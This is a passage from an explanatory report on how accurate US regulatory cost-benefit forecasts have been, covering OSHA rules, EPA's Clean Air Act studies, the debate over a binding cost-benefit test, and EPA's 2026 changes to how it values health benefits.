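OSHA's staff told Seong and Mendeloff that the figures were estimates of what would happen if every employer complied fully, not predictions. The researchers accept this as a reasonable basis for comparison, because OSHA must show that full compliance is feasible and estimates costs on the same assumption. But they object that OSHA also seemed to assume that training would end all the unsafe behavior it addressed.

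If some firms ignore a rule, costs and benefits both fall short of the forecast. If a share s of firms complies, and they are typical of the rest:

Net benefit = s × (B − C)

where B and C are the benefit and cost under full compliance. The table shows why a researcher who measures only spending can misread the result. It uses an invented rule with a forecast cost of $20 million and a forecast benefit of $30 million.

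| | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | $20 million | $30 million | +$10 million |
| All firms comply by a cheaper method | $10 million | $30 million | +$20 million |
| Half the firms comply | $10 million | $15 million | +$5 million |
| All firms pay for training, which works half as well as expected | $20 million | $15 million | −$5 million |

The agency overestimated the cost by a factor of two in both the second and third rows. The rule is twice as good as forecast in the second row, where firms use a cheaper method, and half as good in the third, where only half the firms comply. The third row resembles the case of the lead smelters that spent little and left their air above the limit. In the last row, the rule fails even though the cost forecast is exactly right.

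Firms that ignore a rule are often not typical. The benefit per dollar spent may be higher than forecast if these firms have the highest costs, or lower if they have the most dangerous workplaces. Seong and Mendeloff could not tell whether the safety standards fell short because employers ignored them or because complying did little good. Stricter enforcement would help only if employers were ignoring the standards.

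### The Clean Air Act from 1970 to 1990

OSHA overestimated the benefits of the safety standards. The Clean Air Act of 1970 is the leading example of a law that brought more benefits than expected, and hardly anyone could have estimated its largest benefit beforehand.

In 1990 Congress ordered EPA to study what the Clean Air Act had achieved. EPA modeled the US economy from 1970 to 1990 with and without the act and estimated emissions in both cases. It then calculated the difference in air quality, the effects of that difference on health, crops, materials and visibility, and the dollar value of those effects. The economist Freeman, who sat on the panel that reviewed the study, compares its results with an estimate for 1978 that Freeman published in 1982. All amounts are in billions of 2000 dollars per year.

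| | Freeman's estimate for 1978 | EPA, 1975 | EPA, 1980 | EPA, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 57.3 | 468 | 1,225 | 1,644 |
| Costs | 43.8 | 18.0 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Benefits ÷ costs | 1.3 | 26 | 45 | 48 |

EPA's benefit estimate for 1980 is more than 20 times Freeman's for 1978, while its cost estimate is about 40% lower. Freeman attributes most of the difference in benefits to four changes. EPA put a higher value on each death avoided and believed that pollution killed more people. It also assumed that air quality would have been worse without the act, and it covered later years, when the air was cleaner.

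Three-quarters of the benefits in EPA's study come from preventing early deaths due to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometers across. Preventing chronic bronchitis from the same particles adds 8% by Freeman's account, and removing lead from gasoline adds another 8%. Everything else accounts for at most about a tenth.

The main evidence on fine particles came more than 20 years after the act. A 1993 study covered six cities, and a larger one in 1995 followed more than 500,000 people in 151 cities for eight years. Both found higher death rates where the air contained more particles. When Freeman published the earlier estimate in 1982, researchers still disagreed about whether particles caused early deaths.

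An analyst in 1970 would therefore have had to leave out most of what EPA later counted, or guess at it. According to Freeman, nobody had comprehensively estimated the act's likely benefits and costs when Congress was considering it. The 1982 estimate is the best available guide to what a test would have found, though a generous one, because it drew on a decade of research that followed the act. It put benefits only 30% above costs, with wide uncertainty, so the act could easily have failed a test in 1970.

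The limits on car emissions would have been at particular risk of failing a cost-benefit test. Freeman estimated in 1982 that they had benefits of $0.8 billion a year and costs of $20.1 billion, while controls on factories and power plants had benefits of $56.5 billion and costs of $23.8 billion. But without the car limits and the catalytic converters they brought, refiners would have removed lead from gasoline more slowly. The 1982 estimate for cars did not include the benefit of removing lead sooner.

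### Objections to the forty-to-one ratio

The baseline is open to dispute. Particle emissions had already fallen between 1950 and 1970, but EPA's model projected that they would have risen after 1970 without the act, mainly because of power plants and vehicles. EPA assumed that governments would have added no controls beyond those in place in 1970. If states would have tightened their own rules without the act, EPA overstated both the act's benefits and its costs.

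Critics also questioned EPA's estimate of the number of deaths and the value it placed on each. EPA's figures imply that particles contributed to about a tenth of all US deaths, which some economists thought was too many. An independent research institute reanalyzed the two studies in 2000 and confirmed their findings. EPA valued each death at $6.3 million in 2000 dollars, a figure that came mostly from the wages of workers aged about 40. Many of the people who die from particles are over 70, so they lose fewer years of life and might be willing to pay less for a small reduction in risk.

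Randall Lutter and Richard Belzer objected that the estimated benefits, about $30 trillion over 20 years, were implausible because they roughly equaled the net worth of all US households in 1990. Freeman replied that it was misleading to compare benefits received over two decades with wealth at a single date. The benefits were about 20% of personal income over the same years, and Freeman thought people might have paid that much to avoid the pollution EPA projected.

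These objections cast much more doubt on the ratio of 40 than on the conclusion that benefits exceeded costs. If particles killed half as many people as EPA thought, and each death avoided was worth half as much, the ratio would fall from 40 to 17.5. Adding 35% to costs for effects on the wider economy, the top of Freeman's range, would lower it to 13. If a different baseline then halved the benefits and left costs unchanged, benefits would still be more than six times costs.

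A ratio for the whole act does not show that each part of it was worthwhile, and EPA's reviewers criticized the agency for not separating the programs. The economist Robert Hahn examined forecasts for 35 rules that EPA issued under the act between 1981 and 1996. Only 19 were forecast to have significant net benefits, and the 1985 lead rule accounted for almost two-thirds of the total. Freeman argues that vehicle controls other than the removal of lead cost more than they were worth, even on the figures in EPA's 1997 study. That is hard to reconcile with the totals, because even a fiftieth of the 1990 benefits would be $33 billion, while all vehicle controls cost $8.8 billion.

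Both early particle studies compared people in different cities, who may also differ in ways that researchers fail to measure. Later studies followed places as their air became cleaner, which is closer to a natural experiment. Resources for the Future cites two such studies, from 2013 and 2019, which found that U.S. life expectancy rose as fine particles declined. The two studies cover periods with different pollution levels, so the effect is not limited to very dirty air. However, other things that lengthen life, such as less smoking, can change at the same time. The studies also support the link between particles and deaths rather than EPA's total in dollars.

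For later rules, whether benefits exceed costs can depend on the value assigned to reductions in fine particles. In 1999 EPA forecast that most of the Clean Air Act's 1990 amendments would bring benefits of $145 billion in 2010, about four times their cost. Reductions in particles accounted for $139 billion of that. The remaining $6 billion was less than the $12 billion cost of the provisions on vehicles and fuels alone.

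### What EPA puts in money in 2026

In its analysis for a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) stopped assigning dollar values to the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency still describes the health effects in words, reports emissions in tons, and gives costs and savings in dollars.

The turbine rule's estimated net savings are $34 million to $87 million at a 3% discount rate, because it relaxes the limit for some efficient turbines that use less fuel. EPA's yearly figures add up to anything from a 765-ton fall to a 220-ton rise by 2032 in emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles. The savings include 30 years of lower fuel bills for each efficient turbine, but the emissions figures stop in 2032.

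Later documents follow the same pattern. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026), published in February, covers the repeal of stricter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. It gives power companies' savings in dollars, while the only table in its benefits chapter lists the health effects of ozone and particles. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), published in October, gives the economic gains from changing oil and gas standards in dollars and lists the increases in emissions separately.

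Leaving out health benefits does not always change whether a policy passes a cost-benefit test. In 2024, EPA estimated that the mercury amendments would cost $860 million over ten years and bring $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. On those figures, repealing the amendments passes the test unless their benefits without a dollar value were worth at least another $430 million.

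Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the September 2026 repeal of greenhouse gas limits for power plants will make the air dirtier, and that the lost health benefits are worth more than twice the savings EPA expects. It projects 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050 from the repeal combined with actual and proposed changes to vehicle standards. Both figures are forecasts, and they rely on the kind of method that EPA now rejects. Bryan Hubbell, a co-author, led the EPA team that developed the agency's software for estimating health benefits.

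### The arguments over EPA's practice

EPA's most specific complaint is about its former shortcut for smaller rules, which was to multiply the tons of pollution removed by a national average benefit per ton. A ton released upwind of a large city does far more harm than one released in an empty region, and weather and other pollutants affect how much of it turns into particles. EPA is right that a national average hides these differences, but that is a reason to model where the pollution goes, and the February analysis of the mercury repeal did include maps of the expected changes in ozone and particles.

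EPA also doubts the benefits of cleaning air that already meets the national standards, because the health effects at low concentrations are less certain. Resources for the Future responds that expert reviews have found no safe threshold for fine particles, and that some studies find a steeper effect at low concentrations. If EPA had counted no benefits below the old limit, it would have had little reason to lower the yearly limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to 9 in 2024, a change it expected to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032.

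EPA is also concerned that reductions in particles and ozone accounted for most of the benefits, even for rules aimed at other pollutants. That may be a reason to ask whether a rule aimed directly at particles would be cheaper. But analysts should still count the avoided deaths, because cost-benefit analysis is supposed to include every significant effect of a decision, intended or not.

The strongest objection to the new practice is that EPA applies its doubts to benefits but not to costs. Resources for the Future notes that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for health benefits for decades, while the turbine analysis has only a few lines on uncertainty in costs. For smaller turbines, EPA lacked data on the cost of the controls it expected firms to use. It used the cost of a different technology instead and acknowledged that the result was probably too high, but still published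 the dollar figure.

EPA told Axios that it would return to dollar values once its updated models met "rigorous" standards, and in its turbine analysis it promised peer review of any new methods.

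## Would requiring a favourable analysis have led to better decisions?

A wrong forecast matters less if the government would have made the same decision with the right one. Agencies' estimates of costs and benefits were often wrong by large factors, but many of those errors could not have changed the decision. Judging a legal requirement that every rule pass a cost-benefit test would require knowing how many good and bad rules it would have stopped, and how much was at stake in each. The evidence suggests that the requirement would have stopped many rules whose measured benefits were far below their costs, though it might also have stopped a few whose benefits turned out to be very large.

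### When a forecast error becomes a decision error

Suppose an agency expects a rule to cost $80 million a year, but the true cost is $40 million. It estimates the benefits correctly and adopts the rule only if they exceed the expected cost.

| Benefits | Net benefit at the forecast cost of 80 | Net benefit at the true cost of 40 | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +20, adopt | +60, adopt | None |
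| 60 | −20, reject | +20, adopt | Society loses 20 a year |
| 30 | −50, reject | −10, reject | None |

If an agency expects a rule to cost 40 but it actually costs 80, the error leads to a wrong decision only if the benefits are between 40 and 80. With benefits of 60, for example, the agency would wrongly adopt the rule.

An error in benefits can cancel the error in costs or make it worse:

Forecast ratio = true ratio × (forecast benefit / true benefit) / (forecast cost / true cost)

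If an agency estimates both benefits and costs at twice their true value, the ratio between them is still right. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* reports a slight tendency to overestimate both, which may have changed few conclusions about whether a rule's benefits exceeded its costs.

Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, describe two larger errors from the White House budget office's 2005 review of 47 rules. For formaldehyde, OSHA overestimated costs by a factor of two and benefits by a factor of at least ten, so its benefit-cost ratio was at least five times too high. For a 1977 rule on DBCP, a pesticide used on grapes, EPA estimated the benefits accurately but overestimated the costs by a factor of 20. A binding test would have wrongly rejected the DBCP rule if its benefits were between one and 20 times its true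 cost.

Across the 47 rules, the budget office found that agencies were more likely to overestimate the ratio of benefits to costs than to underestimate it. At face value, this means a binding test would have approved too many rules, the opposite of what Ackerman and colleagues fear. But Hahn and Tetlock warn that the sample is not random and that small changes to it can reverse the result. The sample, like the cost surveys, also leaves out any good rule that was never issued because of a bad forecast.

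### The argument over a binding test

Some supporters of cost-benefit analysis think that early environmental rules dealt with obvious problems and that later ones need closer scrutiny. Ackerman and colleagues reply that the early rules should then pass a cost-benefit test easily, and they offer their three cases as evidence that these rules would not. They say health rules do badly on the test because the early evidence is incomplete, and harms that nobody has measured yet are "in effect, valued at zero".

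Regulatory analyses commonly leave important benefits unquantified. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, examined 45 analyses of major EPA rules issued between 2002 and 2015. In 80% of them, EPA lacked the data to quantify benefits that it said were, or might be, important, significant or substantial. For arsenic in drinking water, EPA left out five of the seven cancers linked to arsenic. For mercury from power plants, it valued only one health effect, the lower IQ of children whose mothers ate fish caught for recreation in US waters. GAO found that all 23 EPA analyses it reviewed put a dollar value on costs, but only 11 put one on benefits.

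Regulation can also produce the missing data. Sinden points out that the studies showing the extent of the harm from fine particles used readings from monitoring stations installed after the Clean Air Act.

Leaving out a benefit counts against a rule unless the measured benefits already exceed the cost, and officials can take advantage of this. In 2017, according to Sinden, EPA cut the estimated benefits of a rule protecting wetlands by 85% to 90% by reclassifying as unquantifiable some benefits that it had previously valued in dollars. The rule's costs then appeared to exceed its benefits, which helped the administration argue for repeal. In 2026, EPA stopped valuing the health effects of fine particles and ozone in dollars. It can still consider those effects while the analysis is only advisory, but a binding test that compared dollar totals would count them as zero.

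Carlin replies by separating three policies. Congress could require every rule to pass a cost-benefit test. The president could require an analysis but let the agency decide. Or the government could do without such analysis, which Carlin believes is what Ackerman and colleagues want. Carlin defends the second policy, which is the current one. An agency may still make an "economic leap of faith", but Carlin argues that the public should know when it does. Analysts can describe effects they cannot quantify, and where data are poor, the government should pay for better data before deciding. Carlin adds that the Clean Air Act generally doesn't make economic efficiency a criterion, so an unfavourable analysis alone could not have blocked the 1973 lead rule.

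The two sides are partly arguing about different proposals. Ackerman and colleagues object to making economics "the gatekeeper", but they accept that it has sometimes helped to improve regulations. Carlin doesn't show that a binding test would have worked well, and concedes that the vinyl chloride limit might have failed it. Arguments against a binding test don't count against advisory analysis.

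Carlin advises getting better data but overlooks what is lost by waiting. Suppose that a rule costs 80 a year and that its benefits are equally likely to be 20 or 160 a year. The average benefit is 90, so adopting the rule has an expected gain of 10 a year, although a reviewer who counted only the certain benefit of 20 would reject it. A study will reveal the true benefit in three years. If the government waits for the study, it gains nothing until then and an average of 40 a year afterwards, because it will adopt the rule only if the benefit is 160. If it adopts the rule now and repeals it if the benefit turns out to be 20, it gains the same average of 40 a year after the study and an expected 10 a year before it. Waiting can be better if firms must pay most of the cost at the start and cannot recover it.

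### What counts as the right decision

Half the time, the rule in this example would lose 60 a year until it was repealed, but adopting it would still have been a sound decision on the information available. An agency can also ignore the evidence and be lucky. Good results in three cases therefore do not prove that the regulators used a better method than cost-benefit analysis. Methods have to be compared by their results over many decisions.

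Judging whether decisions would have been better also requires a standard for a good result. EPA uses the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, according to Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future. Under this criterion, a rule is beneficial if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose, even if they never do. By that standard, an analysis with complete and correct figures would give the right answer by definition, and critics could only dispute the figures.

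*Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2018) defends a different standard. It argues that if a company would have to spend $2 to prevent $1 of harm to someone who receives no compensation, the expense can never justify letting the harm happen. By that standard, a rule that costs 80 and prevents harm worth 40 is right, and a cost-benefit test would reject it even if the figures were accurate. Whether requiring a favourable analysis would have improved decisions therefore depends on the standard used to judge them.

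For vinyl chloride and lead, Ackerman and colleagues mostly avoid this problem. They argue that compliance was cheaper or the harm greater than anyone knew, and a supporter of cost-benefit analysis should accept that as relevant. Carlin is therefore unfair to say that they want regulations approved even when the losses exceed the gains. However, they assume that building the Grand Canyon dams would have been wrong. Under the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, the answer depends on whether the canyon was worth more than the savings on electricity, and they reject that comparison.

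Carlin also asks how the critics would tell good rules from bad ones without "30 added years of experience", and their article does not give a method. Acting on serious but incomplete evidence would have led to the vinyl chloride and lead rules, but it would also lead to expensive rules against some hazards that later prove minor.

### What a study of successes cannot show

Ackerman and colleagues chose decisions already regarded as successes, so their study could show which good rules the test would have blocked, but not which bad ones. Suppose that agencies propose 100 rules, half of which would do more good than harm, and that a binding test blocks 20 of the 50 good rules and 40 of the 50 bad ones. A researcher who studies only the successes will find that the test would have blocked 40% of them, but will miss the 40 bad rules it would also have blocked. Applying the test leads to the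 correct decision on 70 of the 100 rules, compared with 50 if the government adopts them all.

The test could still do more harm than good, even if it blocked more bad rules than good ones. Suppose each good rule is worth 60 and each bad one loses 20. Blocking 20 good rules and 40 bad ones would give up 1,200 in benefits to avoid 800 in losses.

Nobody has the data to do this calculation for real rules. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, looked for past federal rules whose economic merit researchers had properly assessed afterwards and found only five, all on vehicle safety. Hahn and Tetlock used agencies' forecasts instead. Of 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 with substantial costs and benefits estimated in dollars, 14 would probably have failed a cost-benefit test. Together, those 14 rules had costs that exceeded their measured benefits by about $2.8 billion a year.

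That is the most that stopping those 14 rules could have saved, if the estimates were right. By comparison, EPA expected the 1985 lead rule to bring net benefits of more than $7 billion in 1986 alone, or $1.3 billion without counting the effects on adult blood pressure. Wrongly blocking one rule of that size could cancel much or all of the savings. The set of 95 also excludes rules whose benefits agencies had not valued in dollars, including some homeland security rules. In 2003 and 2004, rules of this kind cost more than $3 billion. A test based on dollar totals would have rejected all of them, whether or not they were worthwhile.

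The critics' cases leave out laws like the one Congress passed in 1990 to make airlines replace many of their noisier planes early. A 1999 study that Hahn and Tetlock cite put the cost at about $10 billion and the benefit to people living near airports at about $5 billion. A cost-benefit test would have counted against the law, but the requirement to analyze rules applies to agencies and not to Congress.

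### Environmental programs that passed and failed

Freeman compiled a broader list in 2002, covering six major US environmental laws whether or not people considered them successes. The programs that passed a cost-benefit test include the removal of lead from gasoline and drinking water and the control of fine particles. Apart from the removal of lead, vehicle pollution controls failed. The table shows the evidence for some of the other programs in 2000 dollars. For comparison, EPA valued each death avoided at $6.3 million.

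| Program | Benefits and costs | Freeman's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Phaseout of CFCs | Benefits of $33 billion a year, costs of $1.8 billion | Passes, with some doubt about the benefits |
| Ten most cost-effective limits on carcinogens in drinking water | $2.9 million per death avoided | Passes |
| Limits on more than 60 other carcinogens in drinking water | $127 million per death avoided | Fails |
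| Cleanup of toxic waste sites | $3.5 million per cancer case avoided on average, but more than $112 million at about 70% of sites | Passes only at the most cost-effective sites |
| Pesticide bans, 1975–1989 | More than $70 million per cancer case avoided | Fails as a whole |
| Clean Water Act | Benefits of $9.9 billion a year, costs of $59.7 billion | Mostly fails |

The drinking water limits are the best evidence here for requiring a favourable analysis. As a package they pass, at $4.7 million per death avoided. But the averages imply that the ten best limits accounted for more than 98% of the avoided deaths and only about 60% of the cost. Testing each limit separately would have saved the other 40% or so of the cost, while losing less than 2% of the avoided deaths. Freeman notes that cancer is the only health effect included in these figures.

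The verdict on the Clean Water Act is less certain. Its estimated benefits cover only people's use and enjoyment of rivers, leaving out lakes, coasts, toxic discharges and public water supply, and the costs come from a different year. For benefits to equal costs, the missing benefits would have to be about five times those counted, which is a lot but not impossible. Freeman also thinks that there were good results on particular rivers and lakes despite the poor total.

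The programs that passed all reduced threats to human health, especially the risk of death, and protected large numbers of people. Economists can measure these benefits relatively well. A program that did not pass may have done little good, or its benefits may be hard to value, such as the protection of wildlife. Pesticide law may also have discouraged companies from developing dangerous chemicals, a benefit that no study of individual bans would detect. Freeman suggests that the public's continued support for such programs may show that people value them more than the studies estimate, but adds that voters may simply believe that polluters pay the whole cost.

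Telling an agency to weigh costs and benefits did not by itself produce better results. The laws on pesticides and toxic substances have called for this since the 1970s. The six major rules that EPA issued under them between 1981 and mid-1996 cost almost $24 billion, while the benefits that the agency had valued in dollars came to little more than $0.3 billion. A study of 245 pesticide decisions found that EPA did respond to both costs and cancer risks, but was willing to impose costs per cancer case avoided of more than ten times the usual value of a statistical life.

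### How often analysis drove the decision

If agencies rarely followed their analyses, the record of US regulation is weak evidence of how well a binding test would work. The best evidence on whether agencies followed their analyses comes from *Economic Analyses at EPA*, Morgenstern's 1997 book of case studies on 12 major rules. Most of its contributors had worked on the analyses they describe. They reported that the analyses helped reduce costs for all 12 rules and increase benefits for five.

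Ackerman and colleagues sorted the same 12 cases by the part that cost-benefit analysis had played:

- For four rules, EPA put no dollar value on the benefits, so it could not compare them with the costs.
- For another four, it valued some benefits but based the decision on other criteria, such as the available technology.
- For two, the analysis supported the decision, but EPA had already made up its mind when the analysts finished.
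- For the last two, on lead in gasoline and lead in drinking water, the analysis was crucial. The same analysts worked on both and used much of the same data.

The two readings are compatible, because analysts could improve the details of a rule without having much influence on whether EPA adopted it. Harrington and Morgenstern give two examples. Studies of the market for asbestos products showed that banning many of them would cost little because substitutes were available. For a rule on water pollution from chemical plants, the analysts noticed that some of the chemicals were evaporating into the air, which EPA's other studies had missed.

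Morgenstern gives three reasons why the analyses often played only a minor part in decisions. Some contained serious technical errors, and for others the science was too uncertain. Many covered too few options to help the people deciding. Agencies often began the analysis after choosing their preferred option. Harrington and Morgenstern say this also pressured analysts not to report bad news about that option.

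The 12 rules are not typical, because they were prominent and their analyses tended to have large budgets. The contributors also had an interest in showing that their work was useful. Economists may well have had less influence on an ordinary rule. EPA had issued all 12 rules, so the book cannot show how often an unfavorable analysis led the agency to drop a proposal.

EPA's own review, *EPA's Use of Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Clark 1987), was more positive. It credited 15 analyses, which had cost about $10 million, with adding more than $10 billion to the net benefits of regulation, often by supporting stricter rules. Even if that figure is much too high, the analyses could easily have been worth their cost. Hahn and Tetlock put the cost of analyzing and reviewing a major rule at about $720,000, so an analysis that leads to a 1% saving on a rule costing $100 million a year would recover its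 cost in the first year.

### When advisory review becomes a veto

Carlin's defense depends on an agency being able to go ahead after an unfavorable analysis. In practice, the White House budget office can send a rule back. Scott Farrow studied 69 health and safety rules proposed between 1967 and 1991. The budget office sent back seven, and the agencies eventually dropped all seven. Harrington and Morgenstern report that the rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved than the ones that went ahead. Review acted as a veto on those seven rules but did little to separate efficient rules from wasteful ones.

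There were only seven rejections, so one unusual rule could have changed the result. Many of the rules also date from the early 1980s, when the review process was new. Outright rejection seems to have been rare later. Of the 600 rules that the budget office reviewed in 2006, it accepted 27% unchanged and 69% with changes. Agencies withdrew or improperly submitted the other 4%.

An agency may also decide not to propose a rule because it expects a poor review. Hahn and Tetlock think this deterrent could be the most important effect of economic analysis, since it prevents wasteful rules without showing up in the statistics. It could just as easily discourage a good rule whose benefits are hard to measure. A regulator in OSHA's position in 1974, with 13 known deaths and a cost forecast of $1 billion, might never have sent a proposal to the White House.

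## What appraisal can do differently

Several remedies could make regulatory estimates more accurate, or at least easier to check. Hardly anyone has tested them, so the argument for most of them is that they would have caught past errors. EPA's 2026 repeal of its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles shows how much these remedies could matter, since the agency and its critics disagree by well over a trillion dollars.

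### Saying what kind of figure it is

An agency that has to prove an industry can afford a rule needs to know the most that compliance could cost, whereas a cost-benefit test needs the expected cost. Agencies often publish one figure and let readers use it for both purposes. For cotton dust, OSHA could have published both its figure for retrofits and a lower estimate for mills that replaced their machines. The lower estimate might still have been too high, but readers would have known the likely direction of the error.

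Fraas and colleagues also mention that an agency may see no point in refining a rough cost estimate if benefits are far larger than costs. That is a reasonable way to save staff time, but years later a researcher may treat the estimate as the agency's best guess. A sentence explaining how the agency arrived at the estimate would prevent this.

A best estimate also has to allow for firms choosing how to comply. Fraas and colleagues recommend using economic models of the regulated industry, in which firms pick the cheapest of several methods, instead of engineering estimates for one chosen technology. Such a model includes only the methods that analysts put into it, so it would not have predicted the new process for stripping gas out of PVC resin.

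Morgenstern and Landy proposed that agencies ask interested parties about issues and methods as soon as the analysis begins. Companies tend to correct only the estimates that are too low. Harrington and Morgenstern suggested including experts with no stake in the rule, who have as much reason to point out estimates that are too high as those that are too low.

### Updating the estimate when the rule changes

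An agency that softens a rule shortly before publishing it should rerun the analysis for the final version and keep both results. EPA reran its analysis for the 2026 vehicle repeal. The proposal had counted savings from dropping some limits on other pollutants, but the final rule kept those limits. EPA therefore put the cost of particulate filters back into its model, which reduced the estimated savings, according to the repeal's impact analysis, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026).

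The same applies to changes after adoption, such as those EPA made to the aldicarb ban and the biofuel rule. A dated record of each version and its expected cost would let later researchers compare actual spending with the forecast for the same version.

### Ranges and break-even figures

Analysts can give a range for a benefit when they have some evidence about it, and a break-even figure when they have almost none. Most analyses already contain the cost estimate needed for a break-even figure. Harrington and Morgenstern cite a study by Hahn and colleagues of 48 US analyses from 1996 to 1999, of which 90% put a dollar value on costs but only 50% put one on benefits, and 29% calculated net benefits. Analysts could quickly have worked out a break-even figure for many of the rest.

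A break-even figure helps only if readers can judge whether it is plausible. In 1974, few people could have said whether the vinyl chloride limit would prevent 110 deaths a year. Readers could at least have seen that the answer depended on the animal experiments, and argued about those.

A range can also mislead if analysts vary only the inputs that favor one side. Fraas and colleagues recommend testing how the result changes with each highly uncertain input, such as the price of reactors in the Grand Canyon case.

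### Costs that fall with experience

Equipment often gets cheaper as manufacturers make more of it. A common way to model this is to assume that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

Cost after d doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^d

If equipment costs $2 million per plant at first, then after three doublings, when manufacturers have made eight times as many units, it costs $1.46 million at a learning rate of 10% and $1.02 million at 20%.

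Harrington and colleagues regard the rate at which costs decline as a key uncertainty, and for some technologies costs rise instead. Reactors became more expensive as utilities built more of them, and ethanol from grasses and farm waste never reached the volumes EPA had expected. An analysis that uses a learning rate should therefore also report the result with no learning. The analyst also has to decide how much of the cost decline would have happened without the rule, because that part belongs in the baseline.

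### Correcting new estimates by past errors

Analysts could also adjust each new forecast by the average error in old ones. Governments already do something similar for their own projects. The UK Treasury, for example, has long told departments to raise early cost estimates for public works to allow for optimism. For regulation, the adjustment would usually lower the cost estimate.

Simpson's argument about ratios shows how this could make a forecast worse. In the example of an unbiased $100 million forecast, the average ratio of forecast to outcome was 1.33. An official who divided the forecast by that ratio would publish $75 million, which is 25% too low.

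Using the ratio of outcome to forecast avoids that mistake, but the data are still scarce. For a new forecast of $100 million, the record of Simpson's 18 rules implies a range of about $9 million to $480 million. Past errors are a better guide to the width of the range than to its middle. Correcting the forecast makes more sense for a narrow group of similar rules, such as market-based ones, for which agencies overestimated unit costs almost every time. Even there, agencies that expect their forecasts to be cut could raise them to compensate.

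### Starting in stages

A regulator can apply a rule to some firms first, or begin with a looser limit, and use the results to decide what to do next. Regulators did this unintentionally with leaded gasoline, when the lead cuts of the 1970s produced the data for the 1985 analysis.

This works only if there is time to learn between the stages and the later stage can still be changed. The two steps of the 1985 lead rule were only six months apart. The acid rain program had five years between its stages, but Congress had already fixed the final cap in 1990. Its first stage also covered the dirtiest plants, whose costs are not a good guide to costs at cleaner ones.

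The invented carcinogen limit covers 50 plants and is expected to prevent four deaths for each year of lower exposure. The regulator could choose ten plants at random to comply two years before the rest. Comparing them with the other 40 would show what the equipment costs and how much the rule lowers exposure. But if the limit works as expected, the delay would lead to about six more deaths among workers at those 40 plants. The regulator also would not learn how many cancers the limit prevents, because they take 20 years to appear.

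Firms in the first group would know that their costs might decide the rule for everyone else, so they would have a reason to overstate them. Their actual costs may also be higher than those of later groups, because equipment makers have had less practice. Staging is most attractive where harm builds up slowly, costs are very uncertain and firms cannot recover the money they spend.

### Planning the check before the rule starts

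Fraas and colleagues conclude that, apart from lucky cases, thorough evaluation will be difficult unless the agency plans it when it adopts the rule. Their own sample, with its many studies of well-documented power plants, supports this. The plan they recommend would name the outcomes of interest, the methods and the data needed. For the invented carcinogen limit, it might include:

- exposure readings at all 50 plants for a year before the rule, taken by the method that inspectors will use afterwards
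- each plant's existing plans to replace equipment, so that researchers can separate that spending from the cost of the rule
- invoices from a sample of plants, which the agency would keep confidential
- the comparison that reviewers will make, and the date on which they will make it

The first two items cannot be collected later. OSHA's electrical safety standard, for example, was already in force when the government began its full count of workplace deaths. Writing down the comparison in advance also makes it harder to choose a flattering one after seeing the results.

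Congress has taken some steps toward this. A 2018 law requires agencies to tell the White House budget office what data they intend to collect for evaluating policy. A 2019 Senate bill, the SMART Act, would have gone further by requiring agencies to include a plan with each significant rule and later analyze the rule's actual costs and benefits.

### Why official reviews rarely recompute the figures

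Every US administration since Carter's has urged agencies to reassess existing rules, as Fraas and colleagues recount, yet agencies seldom recalculate a rule's costs and benefits. One reason is that the orders mostly direct agencies to identify rules to change or drop. In 2017 President Trump told agencies to remove two rules for each new one and to offset the new rule's cost. Agencies responded by forecasting the savings from repealing or revising rules, without checking their earlier forecasts. A separate law requires agencies to review rules within ten years, but only those that significantly affect many small businesses.

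Measuring conditions is also easier than measuring a rule's effect. EPA regularly reports on air quality, and the US Geological Survey reports on rivers. These reports show whether pollution fell, but not how much of the fall a particular rule caused or what the rule cost. To find that out, an agency would need a baseline and spending data from firms, and it generally needs White House approval to ask ten or more firms the same questions. The agency also has little to gain from publishing evidence that its forecast was wrong.

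The European Union and the United Kingdom do more to build review into the process. Under the European Commission's guidelines, staff should evaluate a law before proposing to revise it, and one standard criterion is whether its costs were proportionate to its benefits. A separate board examines some of these evaluations. In the UK, a 2015 act generally requires ministers to put a review clause in new regulations that affect business, with the first review due within five years. The review must consider whether the regulation met its objectives and whether a lighter one could meet them.

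A fixed date makes a review harder to forget, but neither system guarantees that anyone will recalculate the original estimate. The Commission depends on data from national governments, which apply most EU law. A British department can answer the questions the act requires without recalculating the estimate. Much of the detailed work in Europe has come from universities. Harrington and Morgenstern mention a Dutch research center that examined how all of the country's environmental regulation worked in practice.

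### The 2026 repeal of vehicle standards

In February 2026 EPA repealed all federal greenhouse gas limits for new cars and trucks, along with the 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health, which was the basis for the limits. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the savings at over $1.3 trillion from 2027 through 2055. About $1.1 trillion would come from cheaper vehicles, and $200 billion from chargers and related equipment that people would not need to buy.

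That total counts only savings and doesn't subtract the cost of the extra fuel people will buy. McDonald (2026), in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, objects that it includes none of the benefits of the standards. EPA's impact analysis does subtract the costs of repeal, and its four scenarios give very different results. The table is in billions of 2024 dollars, at a 3% discount rate except where noted. As a simple test, the last column shows the results if the savings turn out 25% smaller.

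| Fuel prices and fuel costs counted | Savings | Costs | Net | Net at 7% | Net if savings are 25% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government forecast, all fuel costs | 1,290 | 1,470 | −180 | +89 | −500 |
| Low oil price, all fuel costs | 1,340 | 1,090 | +250 | +320 | −85 |
| Government forecast, first 2.5 years | 1,290 | 500 | +790 | +600 | +470 |
| Low oil price, first 2.5 years | 1,340 | 420 | +920 | +680 | +585 |

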